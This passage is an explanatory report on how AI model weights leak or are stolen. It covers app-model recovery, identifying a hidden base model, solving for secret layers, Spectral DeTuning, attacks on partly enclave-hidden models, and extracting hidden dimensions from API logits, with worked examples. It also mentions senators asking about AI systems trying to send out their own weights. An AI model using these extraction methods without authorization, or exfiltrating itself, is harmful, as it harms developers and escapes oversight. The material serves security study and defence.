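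These measures probably keep established companies, which have money to lose in court, from building products on a leaked model. They do little to stop anonymous hobbyists or a foreign intelligence service. The main limit on an owner's loss is that models become outdated quickly. Mistral was about to surpass the model it lost, and Meta replaced LLaMA with a better public model within five months. The theft of a new model, before its owner had earned anything from it, would cost much more.

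### Models that ship inside apps

Many phone apps run a small neural network on the phone itself, for example to recognize a face or read a bank card. This works without an internet connection and keeps the user's pictures private. It also means the developer has sent the weights to every user.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun, Ruimin Sun and colleagues measured how well developers protect these files. They collected 46,753 popular Android apps, about 12,700 of them from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese app markets. A program searched each app's installation package for model files and traces of machine-learning software, and identified 1,468 apps that use machine learning.

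The researchers judged whether a developer had encrypted a model by measuring the file's entropy, or how random its bytes look. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i, from 0 to 255. Entropy ranges from 0 bits per byte, when all the bytes are identical, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common. Good encryption produces values very close to 8. Compressed files also have high entropy, so the test can mistake them for encrypted ones.

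Of the 1,468 apps, 41%, or about 600, had no protection for their models. Anyone could unpack the app and copy the file.

The researchers then tested a sample of the apps that did protect their models. Encryption protects a file in storage, but ordinary software has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them. The researchers therefore ran the apps and searched the phone's memory when it was likely to hold decrypted models. They recovered models from 66% of the sampled apps, using techniques they describe as unsophisticated. If the same rate held for all the protected apps, an attacker could recover models from about 80% of the apps with machine learning (41% + 0.66 × 59%). This estimate is rough, since the sample may not have been typical.

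Most of the recovered models were commercial products for tasks such as face recognition, malware detection and checking that a camera is looking at a live person. A leaked face-recognition model can do more harm than a lost sale, because someone with the weights can work out privately which altered images fool the model and then try them on the app. Sun and colleagues estimated that a single leaked model could cost those affected millions of dollars.

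*THEMIS* (2025), by Yujin Huang, Zhi Zhang and colleagues, presents a tool that adds watermarks to models inside finished apps. Developers usually ship these models in a format meant only for running them, so the tool first reconstructs a version that it can edit. It then calculates new values for some of the weights, and these values together form the watermark. The researchers tried the tool on 403 apps from Google Play and succeeded with 327 of them (81.14%).

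Huang and colleagues meant their tool as a defence, but it has to read a model before it can edit it, so their result shows that outsiders could still get at the models in at least 327 current apps. The tool's success rate is close to the 80% estimated from the earlier study, but that estimate concerned the recovery of models from apps in general, whereas Huang and colleagues tested watermarking on a chosen set of apps. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether protection improved or worsened between 2021 and 2025.

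Most models inside apps are much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, though developers have started to ship language models too. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small relative of the Gemini models, and keep its weights on the user's computer. The largest models need far more memory than a phone has, so their owners don't face this risk. For models that do run on a phone, the main technical remedy is to decrypt and use the weights only inside an enclave, but few apps do this.

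### Incidents that exposed something else

Headlines about leaks at AI companies often concern material other than a model. Anthropic had two such incidents in March 2026. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system that stored the website's material made every upload public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error in configuring that system.

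The files included drafts in which Anthropic described an unreleased model as the most capable it had trained. Anthropic said the material did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. Nolan's account of the files is consistent with this. It mentions draft announcements, images and plans for a retreat for chief executives, but no weights or dimensions.

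The Claude Code exposure came a few days later and was more useful to competitors. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* explains that Anthropic had left a source map in version 2.1.88 of the program. A source map links the compressed code that customers receive to the original, readable code, and this one pointed to where the original was stored. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* puts the exposure at 2,000 internal files and some 500,000 lines of code.

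Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its code contains no weights. The leak exposed the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and lets it work on a long task. People who read the code also reported a setting that adds fake tools to requests, to spoil the data of anyone who records the model's behaviour to train a rival. Knowing about this setting is of some help to a would-be copyist, but it reveals nothing about the network itself.

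In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems.

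Despite the headline, the article doesn't report that anyone took the weights. The group could use the model, which is black-box access, and Anthropic could end that by closing the route. The group would keep any answers it had saved, which might serve as training data for another model. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that China had already breached the model too. He offered no evidence of this, though he may be right that a capable state could do what the chat group did.

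Linwei Ding's case did involve deliberate theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. This information would help someone build a data centre for training a large model, but it would not let them run any of Google's models.

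The theft of weights is easily confused with the theft of other AI secrets. In spring 2026 the US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about the danger that China would steal weights. *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (盧, 2026) reports that their letter mentions the conviction of a former Google engineer as an example of the theft of AI secrets. The senators themselves distinguished weights from other secrets, explaining that taking weights is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing the finished product.

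### How rare confirmed theft of frontier weights is

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the US lead in AI.

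Alper noted in a Reuters report on the letters that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers.

None of the weight leaks above is the kind of theft Khanna fears. Meta had already shared LLaMA with outside researchers, NovelAI's model was a modified version of a public one, and the Mistral model was old. No one has yet publicly confirmed that anyone has broken into a leading developer and taken the weights of its best closed model.

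The most recent case to involve weights is smaller. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the first on 6 October and found that the attackers had taken billing information and "secrets", such as the keys that programs use to log in to one another. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider and used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October.

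Accounts of what else the attackers took differ in wording. Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data, while Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, refers to incomplete AI models from a limited number of accounts. Inc. Russia says the company's notice lists model weights. The attackers most likely reached customers' unfinished fine-tuned models. Fireworks specializes in open models, so much of what those files contain was probably already public, apart from the customers' own training.

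Fireworks says the evidence points to a criminal group that steals login details to use AI models at the victims' expense or sell the access, so the weights may not have been the goal. Still, the breach shows that a company's weights can escape through a supplier, as Mistral's did through a customer.

Few thefts have been confirmed, perhaps partly because thefts are hard to detect. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a spy agency has no reason to publish its copy. The four leaks in this section became known because someone put the files where strangers could find them. A victim may also prefer not to disclose a theft, and the law doesn't always require it to. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers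 that sign it to report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, but the reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

Khanna's questions, and those from Grassley and Banks, could therefore reveal cases that nobody outside the companies knows about. Grassley and Banks gave the nine companies until 20 May 2026 to reply. They asked whether the companies were confident they could stop hackers backed by the Chinese government from taking weights, and how many Chinese nationals on their staff had access to the weights. They also asked whether each company had a procedure for telling the government if an AI system tried to send out its own weights.

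## What an open-weight base model reveals about closed models built on it

A company can guard its weight file well and still run a model that outsiders largely know, if that model started from weights anyone can download. Training from scratch is expensive, so many companies take an open-weight model, called the base, and fine-tune it on their own data. *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (Krishna and Papernot, 2020) already described this as a popular approach to language processing.

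A closed model built on an open-weight base has the same architecture as the base, because the old weights only fit a network of the same shape. It normally keeps the tokenizer too, since each row of the table that turns tokens into vectors belongs to one token. Some developers freeze most layers during training, so those layers keep exactly the public weights. Others let every weight change, but usually by small amounts. Learning the name of the base therefore turns black-box access into grey-box access without any further leak, because anyone who knows it can look up the dimensions and download weights similar to the secret ones.

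### How outsiders recognize a base

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and didn't mention a base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn found the base within hours. Fynn passed the assistant's traffic through a recording program on a local machine and saw the model's internal name in plain text. besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* gives the name as kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, which suggests Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

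Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large, mostly code dataset before reinforcement learning. Nothing had been stolen, and Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership, according to Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*.

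Kimi K2.5 has the same language network as Kimi K2, so a rival can now look up Composer 2's dimensions in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2. Composer 2's weights are less certain. eWeek reports that Lee Robinson of Cursor said about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that he said a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. Neither figure shows how much training changed the weights, because long training in small steps can leave them close to their starting values. Knowing the architecture remained useful for the next version, Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as built from the same open weights.

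An internal name is easy to read, but a developer can easily change it or leave a misleading one in place. The tokenizer is harder to disguise. Many services charge by the token and so report how many each request used. A rare word might be four tokens in one public vocabulary and seven in another, so if the counts match for hundreds of odd strings, the service almost certainly uses that vocabulary. According to besthub.dev, a team at Moonshot tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. The site is a weak source, but the test is easy to do. A match doesn't prove that the weights are related, because a developer can train a new network with an old tokenizer.

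A closed model's answers can also suggest which base model it was built on. The name it gives itself is poor evidence, because a model can learn a name from text on the web. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, whose answers are common on the web, although DeepSeek never had the weights of an OpenAI chat model to build on. Rare faults, such as a particular token that the model can't repeat correctly, are better evidence because a developer is less likely to notice and remove them.

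*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a more systematic test for services built on public encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into a vector. The attacker lists candidate encoders and, for each one, creates an input that the encoder maps to nearly the same vector as a quite different input. If the service gives similar outputs for both inputs, it probably uses that encoder. The test can identify the base encoder with some confidence, but only if that encoder is on the list.

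### Solving for the secret layer

How much an attacker gains from knowing the base model depends on what the developer changed, and the attacker gains most when only one layer is secret. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers built on BERT, a public encoder from Google. BERT turns a sentence into a vector, and the developer adds a final layer that turns the vector into a score for each label, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

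The final layer computes the scores as Ay + b, where y is the vector from the encoder, A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of biases. If the developer froze BERT and trained only A and b, an attacker can run the public copy of BERT on any sentence to get y, and send the same sentence to the service to get the answer. Each sentence gives linear equations in which only A and b are unknown. The attacker only needs to know y, and doesn't have to find a sentence that produces a particular y, which would be difficult.

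The service usually returns probabilities or their logarithms instead of raw scores. The logarithm of each label's probability is that label's score minus an amount that is the same for every label, so subtracting one logarithm from another cancels that amount. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the attacker sends three sentences.

| Vector from the public encoder | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Difference of the logarithms |
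|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.8176 | 0.1824 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0.9707 | 0.0293 | 3.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0.3775 | 0.6225 | −0.5 |

Call the unknown weights u and v and the unknown bias c. The table gives three equations:

- u + v + c = 1.5
- 2u + v + c = 3.5
- u + 3v + c = −0.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives u = 2. Subtracting it from the third gives 2v = −2, so v = −1, and then c = 0.5. The attacker can now predict every answer without the service. For a sentence with the vector (3, 2), the difference between the two scores is 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, which gives a 98.9% probability of "positive". The attacker has found only the difference between the two labels' weights, not each label's weights, but the copy is functionally equivalent because adding the same amount to both scores never changes a probability.

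Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked two versions of BERT in this way. The larger, BERT-base, produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the attacker needs 769 sentences. With exactly that many, the researchers copied a film-review classifier, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. On a second task, where the model uses three labels to classify how two sentences relate, they used 1,536 queries to make the calculation more stable and again reached 100% agreement. Earlier attackers had trained copies of such classifiers on tens of thousands of answers.

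Few companies would want to sell the models that were copied perfectly. With BERT frozen, the film-review classifier was right 75% of the time, and the three-label classifiers only 43% to 45%, when guessing would give 33%. Fine-tuning the encoder along with the final layer raised the accuracy with BERT-base to 91% on film reviews and 83% on the three-label task, but it also made the public encoder a poor substitute for the secret one. The copy of the film-review model agreed with the original on 83% of inputs after 1,821 queries. For the three-label task, agreement was only 44% after 3,456 queries, which makes the copy almost worthless. Agreement was lower when the researchers fine-tuned the encoder more strongly.

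They also tried a hybrid attack that first fine-tunes the public encoder on the service's answers, to make it resemble the secret one, and then uses the same answers to solve the equations for the final layer. With up to 39,270 queries, the hybrid was more accurate than training alone in 17 of 18 tests, by their count, though the gains were at most 3 percentage points in accuracy and 4 in agreement. With only one or two thousand queries, training alone usually did better. Most of the hybrid's success comes from starting with the right encoder, and solving for the final layer adds a little.

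The equations also work with ordinary sentences as queries. Real film reviews produced a better copy than random strings did, so a defence that looks for strange queries wouldn't detect the attack. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected that a service could help protect itself by rounding its probabilities or adding noise to them, but they didn't test this.

### Recovering a hidden base from its published descendants

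A developer may instead keep the base model secret and publish only fine-tuned versions, for example because the base will answer dangerous questions that the fine-tuned versions refuse. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone can recover the base's weights by combining several of these versions.

Their attack works on models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that many developers use. LoRA leaves each matrix W of the base model fixed and trains an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. In the language model Mistral-7B, a typical attention matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. If the thin matrices are 4,096 × 64 and 64 × 4,096, the addition has only 524,288 adjustable numbers, about 3% as many, and its rank is at most 64. The developer can add the product to W and publish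 the sum, and nobody can work out W from that sum alone.

Recovering the original weight matrix becomes possible with several fine-tuned versions of it. In the simplest case, each fine-tune changed a single, different row, which is a change of rank 1. Someone with three versions could then recover every row of the original by taking the values that at least two versions share. Real LoRA additions change all the rows, but each does so along only a few directions, and the versions still match in the other directions.

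The attack, called Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix and a separate low-rank addition for each version:

1. Take the average of the published matrices as a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each published matrix, and keep only the part of the difference that a matrix of the allowed rank can best represent. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds this part exactly.
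3. Subtract these parts from the published matrices and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

The method needs no training data and doesn't run the model. It converges better if it starts with a rank limit of 1 and gradually raises it. With this schedule, more than 95% of the layers in the image generator Stable Diffusion reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with under 40% without it.

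An attacker may not know the rank either, but can estimate it by subtracting one published model from another. The base cancels out, and the rank of what remains is at most the sum of the two unknown ranks. Comparing all the pairs gave the correct ranks in each of hundreds of trials. Subtraction can also show whether two weight files share a base. When Horwitz and colleagues added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of descendants of version 1.5, its difference from the others had full rank, so they could identify and remove it.

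The table gives the error as a power of ten, so −16 means a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶, or an error of roughly 10⁻⁸ in a typical weight.

| Base model | Versions used | Error of a single version | Error of their average | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on example conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
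| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on laboratory conditions. The recovered Mistral model gave nearly the same answers as the original, and the calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of older gaming GPUs.

All these bases were already public, because the researchers needed the original weights to measure the error. They knew of no developer that had yet released several LoRA versions of a base while hiding the base. The attack fails when there are too few versions or when fine-tuning changes the weights too much. In one test on the image classifier, raising the rank from 8 to 32 worsened the error from −15.6 to −4.8, which is no better than plain averaging. The attack also doesn't apply when a developer fine-tunes all the weights, as large companies often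 do for their main releases. A developer that fine-tunes only some layers reveals the base's other layers without any attack, because they are identical in every version.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. In response, *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting the weights with a low-rank key derived from the base model. In its test, Spectral DeTuning broke two simpler schemes, one with a random key and one with a key taken from the fine-tune alone. With the proposed key, the attack's error stayed high even when the attacker collected many versions. The encryption added 0.4% to the computation. The inventors tested it against one existing attack, and an attacker who knows about the encryption might find a better one.

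### Why hiding some of the layers fails

Companies that put models on customers' devices would like to hide them in an enclave, but running the whole network there can be about 50 times slower. Several research groups have therefore proposed hiding only the parts that seem most important and running the rest on the device's graphics chip. They assumed the exposed part reveals little more than the model's answers do.

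*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption against an attacker who can download public models. The attacker takes a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, replaces its layers with the exposed ones wherever possible, and then trains the result on the secret model's answers to queries. The number of queries is less than 1% of the number of training examples. The paper reports attacks on five schemes, across 12 combinations of image classifier and dataset. The table gives the results for one combination, a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into ten classes, and the average over all 12.

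| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the copy (ResNet18) | Average accuracy relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28× |
| The last layer | 87.6% | 3.92× |
| The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03× |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% | 3.91× |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.6% | 3.76× |
| The non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 4.28× |
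| Everything | 19.9% | 1.00× |

The schemes fail because the attacker can replace the hidden layers with those of the public ancestor. If the enclave hides the first four layers, the attacker uses the public model's, which fine-tuning changed only slightly, and corrects the difference with a little training. The multiples would be smaller for an attacker with more queries, who could build a better copy even of a fully hidden model. But the copies of the partly hidden ResNet18 come within nine points of the original's accuracy, which leaves little for the enclave to protect.

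Disguising the exposed weights doesn't help much either. A common disguise shuffles the columns of a matrix and multiplies each by a secret number. Suppose a secret column is (2, −1, 3) and the disguise multiplies it by 4, giving (8, −4, 12). The disguised column still points in the same direction as the original, and the public model has a column (2.1, −1.0, 2.9) that points almost the same way. The attacker can match the two and divide out the factor. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights hidden by ShadowNet, a scheme with a somewhat more elaborate disguise.

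Hiding more layers reduces model stealing, but the extra computation in the enclave cancels the benefit. The four adjustable schemes had to move an average of between 82% and 95% of the computation into the enclave to reduce model stealing to the level of a fully hidden network. The amount needed varied unpredictably. With the last layers of a network called AlexNet hidden in the enclave, 39% of the computation was enough for two datasets, while the other two required all of it.

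Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers training the whole network on private data, which leaves traces in every layer, before deciding what to hide. In the researchers' fix, TEESlice, the developer decides what to hide before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces, called slices, which connect its layers. All the private information ends up in the slices, which all go into the enclave, so the only part left outside is the public model, which anyone can already download.

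The data that passes between the two parts also needs protection, because someone who sees what goes in and out of the slices could reconstruct them. The enclave therefore adds a random number to each number before sending it out. Suppose the public layer multiplies by 3, the secret number is 5, and the random number is 40. The enclave sends 45, so the graphics chip never receives the 5. The chip returns 135, and the enclave subtracts 3 × 40 = 120, which it has computed in advance, to get 15.

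With TEESlice, the average accuracy of the stolen copies fell to 1.23 times the fully hidden level, and statistical tests with larger numbers of queries found no significant difference between the two. The enclave did about 5% of the computation. Excluding AlexNet, the protected models had an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34% compared with the originals. On a desktop computer, they ran 6 to 47 times faster than a model wholly inside the enclave, though slower than an unprotected one. TEESlice only works for models built on a public model, since a model trained from scratch has no public part to leave outside the enclave. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the enclave itself doesn't leak.

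The random numbers protect the data only if the enclave never reuses them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a scheme for language models that saves time by mixing its noise from a fixed set of prepared vectors. With enough queries, an attacker can learn which patterns the noise can form, remove it, and then work out each layer's secret shuffling in turn to recover the full weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) puts the existing disguises into one algebraic form, derives a general attack on them and proposes two new operations to stop it. Because earlier schemes were broken, a company would be wise to wait until others have attacked the new operations before relying on them.

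### What gpt-oss revealed about OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are related to its closed models but are not their base, so outsiders can't assume that the two share any weights. The best-established link is the tokenizer, which OpenAI describes as a superset of the one it uses for GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI had already published that vocabulary, but the gpt-oss release also revealed the vector that a trained OpenAI model assigns to each token.

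*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post, reports that about 936 of these vectors are very short. Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token never appears in the training text, nothing counteracts the shrinking, so its vector ends up short. The short group includes reserved tokens that OpenAI has not yet used, which supports this explanation. The lengths therefore give a fairly reliable list of tokens that were absent from gpt-oss's training text.

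The post then uses the method to find a fault in GPT-5. Its author used the vectors in gpt-oss to choose an unusual token, the Abkhaz word for "population", and asked GPT-5 to repeat it. GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", which suggests that it had learned roughly what the token means but not enough to reproduce it. This is only one example, and it fits two explanations. OpenAI may have trained both models on much of the same text, or on different texts that both contained very little Abkhaz.

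Claims about the closed models' training data need similar care. When GPT-4o appeared in 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. This shows that such phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, but not that GPT-4o or any later model trained on them, because OpenAI could have cleaned the data in between. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI reused filters it had made for GPT-4o to remove dangerous biological and similar material from the training text, but the same filters would still leave different data if applied to different texts.

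Outsiders have also tried to estimate how much text OpenAI has. OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.13 billion parameters for each token. If the chips averaged 40% of the H100's top speed for 16-bit numbers over the 2.1 million chip-hours, they processed about 100 trillion tokens, more than six times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. But the 40% is a guess, and mixtures of experts often run less efficiently. At 10%, the total would be 25 trillion. The hours may also include later stages of training, and OpenAI may have used the same text more than once.

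gpt-oss reveals the least about architecture. It is weak evidence that OpenAI's closed models are also mixtures of experts, which most people already believed, but its dimensions don't determine those of any other model. OpenAI also had good reason to leave its newest ideas out of a design it was giving away.

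## What a model's interface reveals about its size and shape

For a while, customers could measure the hidden dimension of some closed models through the ordinary paid interface. Two groups of researchers showed how in 2024, and companies then restricted their interfaces. Later methods need less information but give much rougher estimates.

### Why logits give away the hidden dimension

The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden vector h by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden dimension. The product, W·h, is a list of logits, one for each token. Each list is a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the numbers in h, so if W has d columns, the lists from any number of prompts span at most d dimensions. For gpt-oss-120b, each list has 201,088 entries, but the lists span at most 2,880 dimensions.

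Take a toy model with five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | −1 |

An outsider sees only the logits. The third list is the second minus the first, and the fourth is the first plus the second, so the last two prompts add no new information. Singular value decomposition can detect such relations across thousands of prompts, where nobody could spot them by eye. It finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called a singular value. For these four lists, the singular values are 13.4, 5.5, 0 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is two.

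The outsider needs more than d prompts, and logits for more than d tokens. Computers round their results, so the surplus singular values are tiny instead of zero, and the outsider looks for where the values suddenly drop.

Log-probabilities can be used instead of logits. Each one differs from its logit by the same amount, and subtracting the list's average from every entry removes that offset. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that a model's probabilities are confined to d dimensions in the same way.

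### How five log-probabilities were enough

No major service returned logits for the whole vocabulary. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also offered an option called logit bias, which let customers ban or encourage words by adding a number to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens.

Together, the two options let a customer work out every logit relative to that of the most likely token. In the toy model, C is the most likely token for prompt 1 and D is the least likely. If the customer adds 10 to D's logit, D moves to the top and C comes second. The service returns both log-probabilities, and D's is higher by 7. Subtracting the 10 shows that D's original logit was 3 below C's. Repeating this with the other tokens gives their logits relative to C's, which is enough for the decomposition.

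With five log-probabilities per answer, each query covers four new tokens, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Someone who only wants the hidden dimension, d, can stop after slightly more than d tokens.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks that work when the service returns only one log-probability or none. With one, the attacker can lower another token's logit, which slightly raises the top token's probability. The size of the rise reveals the other token's probability. With none, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the original top token's. The best version of the attack without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method that uses five log-probabilities.

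### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tried the decomposition on six open models. Their estimate of the hidden dimension was off by at most one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, whose hidden dimension is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions in low-precision arithmetic.

The researchers then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that the dimension they recovered for each model was correct, but asked them not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

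| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole output table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers also extracted the output table, up to an unavoidable ambiguity. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged. The same is true of multiplying W by any invertible d × d matrix G if the earlier layers undo the change, so the attack produces W·G with G unknown. For babbage, G has 4.2 million entries and W about 103 million, so the attack determines most of the table. When the researchers checked their result using the G that best matched it to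 the real table, the typical error was below 0.0007. Random weights gave about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

They prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs of a standard transformer. The model's normalization steps rule out many choices of G, but they have no efficient way to use this. Quantization might help an attacker, since very few choices of G would give every weight a value that a 4-bit or 8-bit format allows. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general, though it may be easier in particular cases.

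The extracted logits also revealed which type of normalization the models use. Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, either with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the vector's average, or with RMSNorm, which doesn't. Subtracting the average removes one dimension, and Carlini and colleagues detected this loss in ada and babbage, which both use LayerNorm.

The output table is only a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those aren't linear. OpenAI confirmed the measurements, which makes them the most reliable published for closed models.

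Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness, but their results were less certain. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's service sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because it ran the model on several machines. The researchers used the gap between the two most likely tokens to tell the variants apart, which raised their estimate of the cost from $512 to $2,724. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two, and that about 500 faulty lists had inflated the count.

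The guess is reasonable but uncertain. Developers often choose dimensions that aren't powers of two, such as 1,536 for babbage-002 and 12,288 for GPT-3. A dimension of 4,608, which is a multiple of 128 within the measured range, would fit the measurements without assuming that any lists were faulty.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters per token, like most models with a hidden dimension of 4,096, but note that a mixture of experts could have many more in total. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, whereas 36 ordinary layers of its width would have about 3.6 billion by the 12d² rule.

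OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Accounts differ on what customers can still see. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offers logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the top 20 logits as output that a standard interface might return. Other researchers describe stricter limits, perhaps because they looked at different services or at different times.

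### Measuring a model through a stricter interface

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes NightVision, an attack on a service that doesn't offer logit bias and returns only the log-probability of each token it produces. NightVision combines these log-probabilities with measurements of how long the service takes to respond.

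An attacker can calculate a model's hidden dimension from its log-probabilities. A language model normally picks its next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeating a prompt produces different tokens, each with its log-probability. The attacker needs a complete table of these log-probabilities, with the same tokens appearing under every prompt. Ordinary prompts keep producing the same few likely tokens. Short strings of random characters from unrelated scripts work better because they spread the probability over more tokens. The attacker also raises the temperature, which spreads it further, and then drops the prompts and tokens that leave the most gaps in the table.

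The singular values of such a table decline gradually, so the researchers estimate the hidden dimension from the point where the curve bends most, then round up to a multiple of 128. In tests on 32 open models with hidden dimensions from 576 to 4,096, the average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve.

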